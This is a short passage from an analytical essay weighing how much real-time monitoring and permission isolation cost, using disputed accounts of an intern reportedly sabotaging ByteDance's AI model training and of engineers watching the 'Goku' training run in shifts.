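Neither position has much evidence about the money and time involved. Lv, in *[Fact Check] TikTok Owner ByteDance Confirms Intern Sabotaged AI Model Training*, quotes an unnamed industry insider who blamed the company's lack of permission isolation. The insider warned that real-time monitoring takes significant investment and coordination between departments, but gave no figures. On the other side, the former colleagues say that from May to July 2024 engineers in Beijing, Shanghai and Seattle watched Goku's training in shifts around the clock and held two handover meetings a day. If that is accurate, open access took up far more of this team's time than file permissions would have. But this is one team's disputed account of an unusual case, and it can't show how much of a burden the same permissions would be for the many teams that are never sabotaged.
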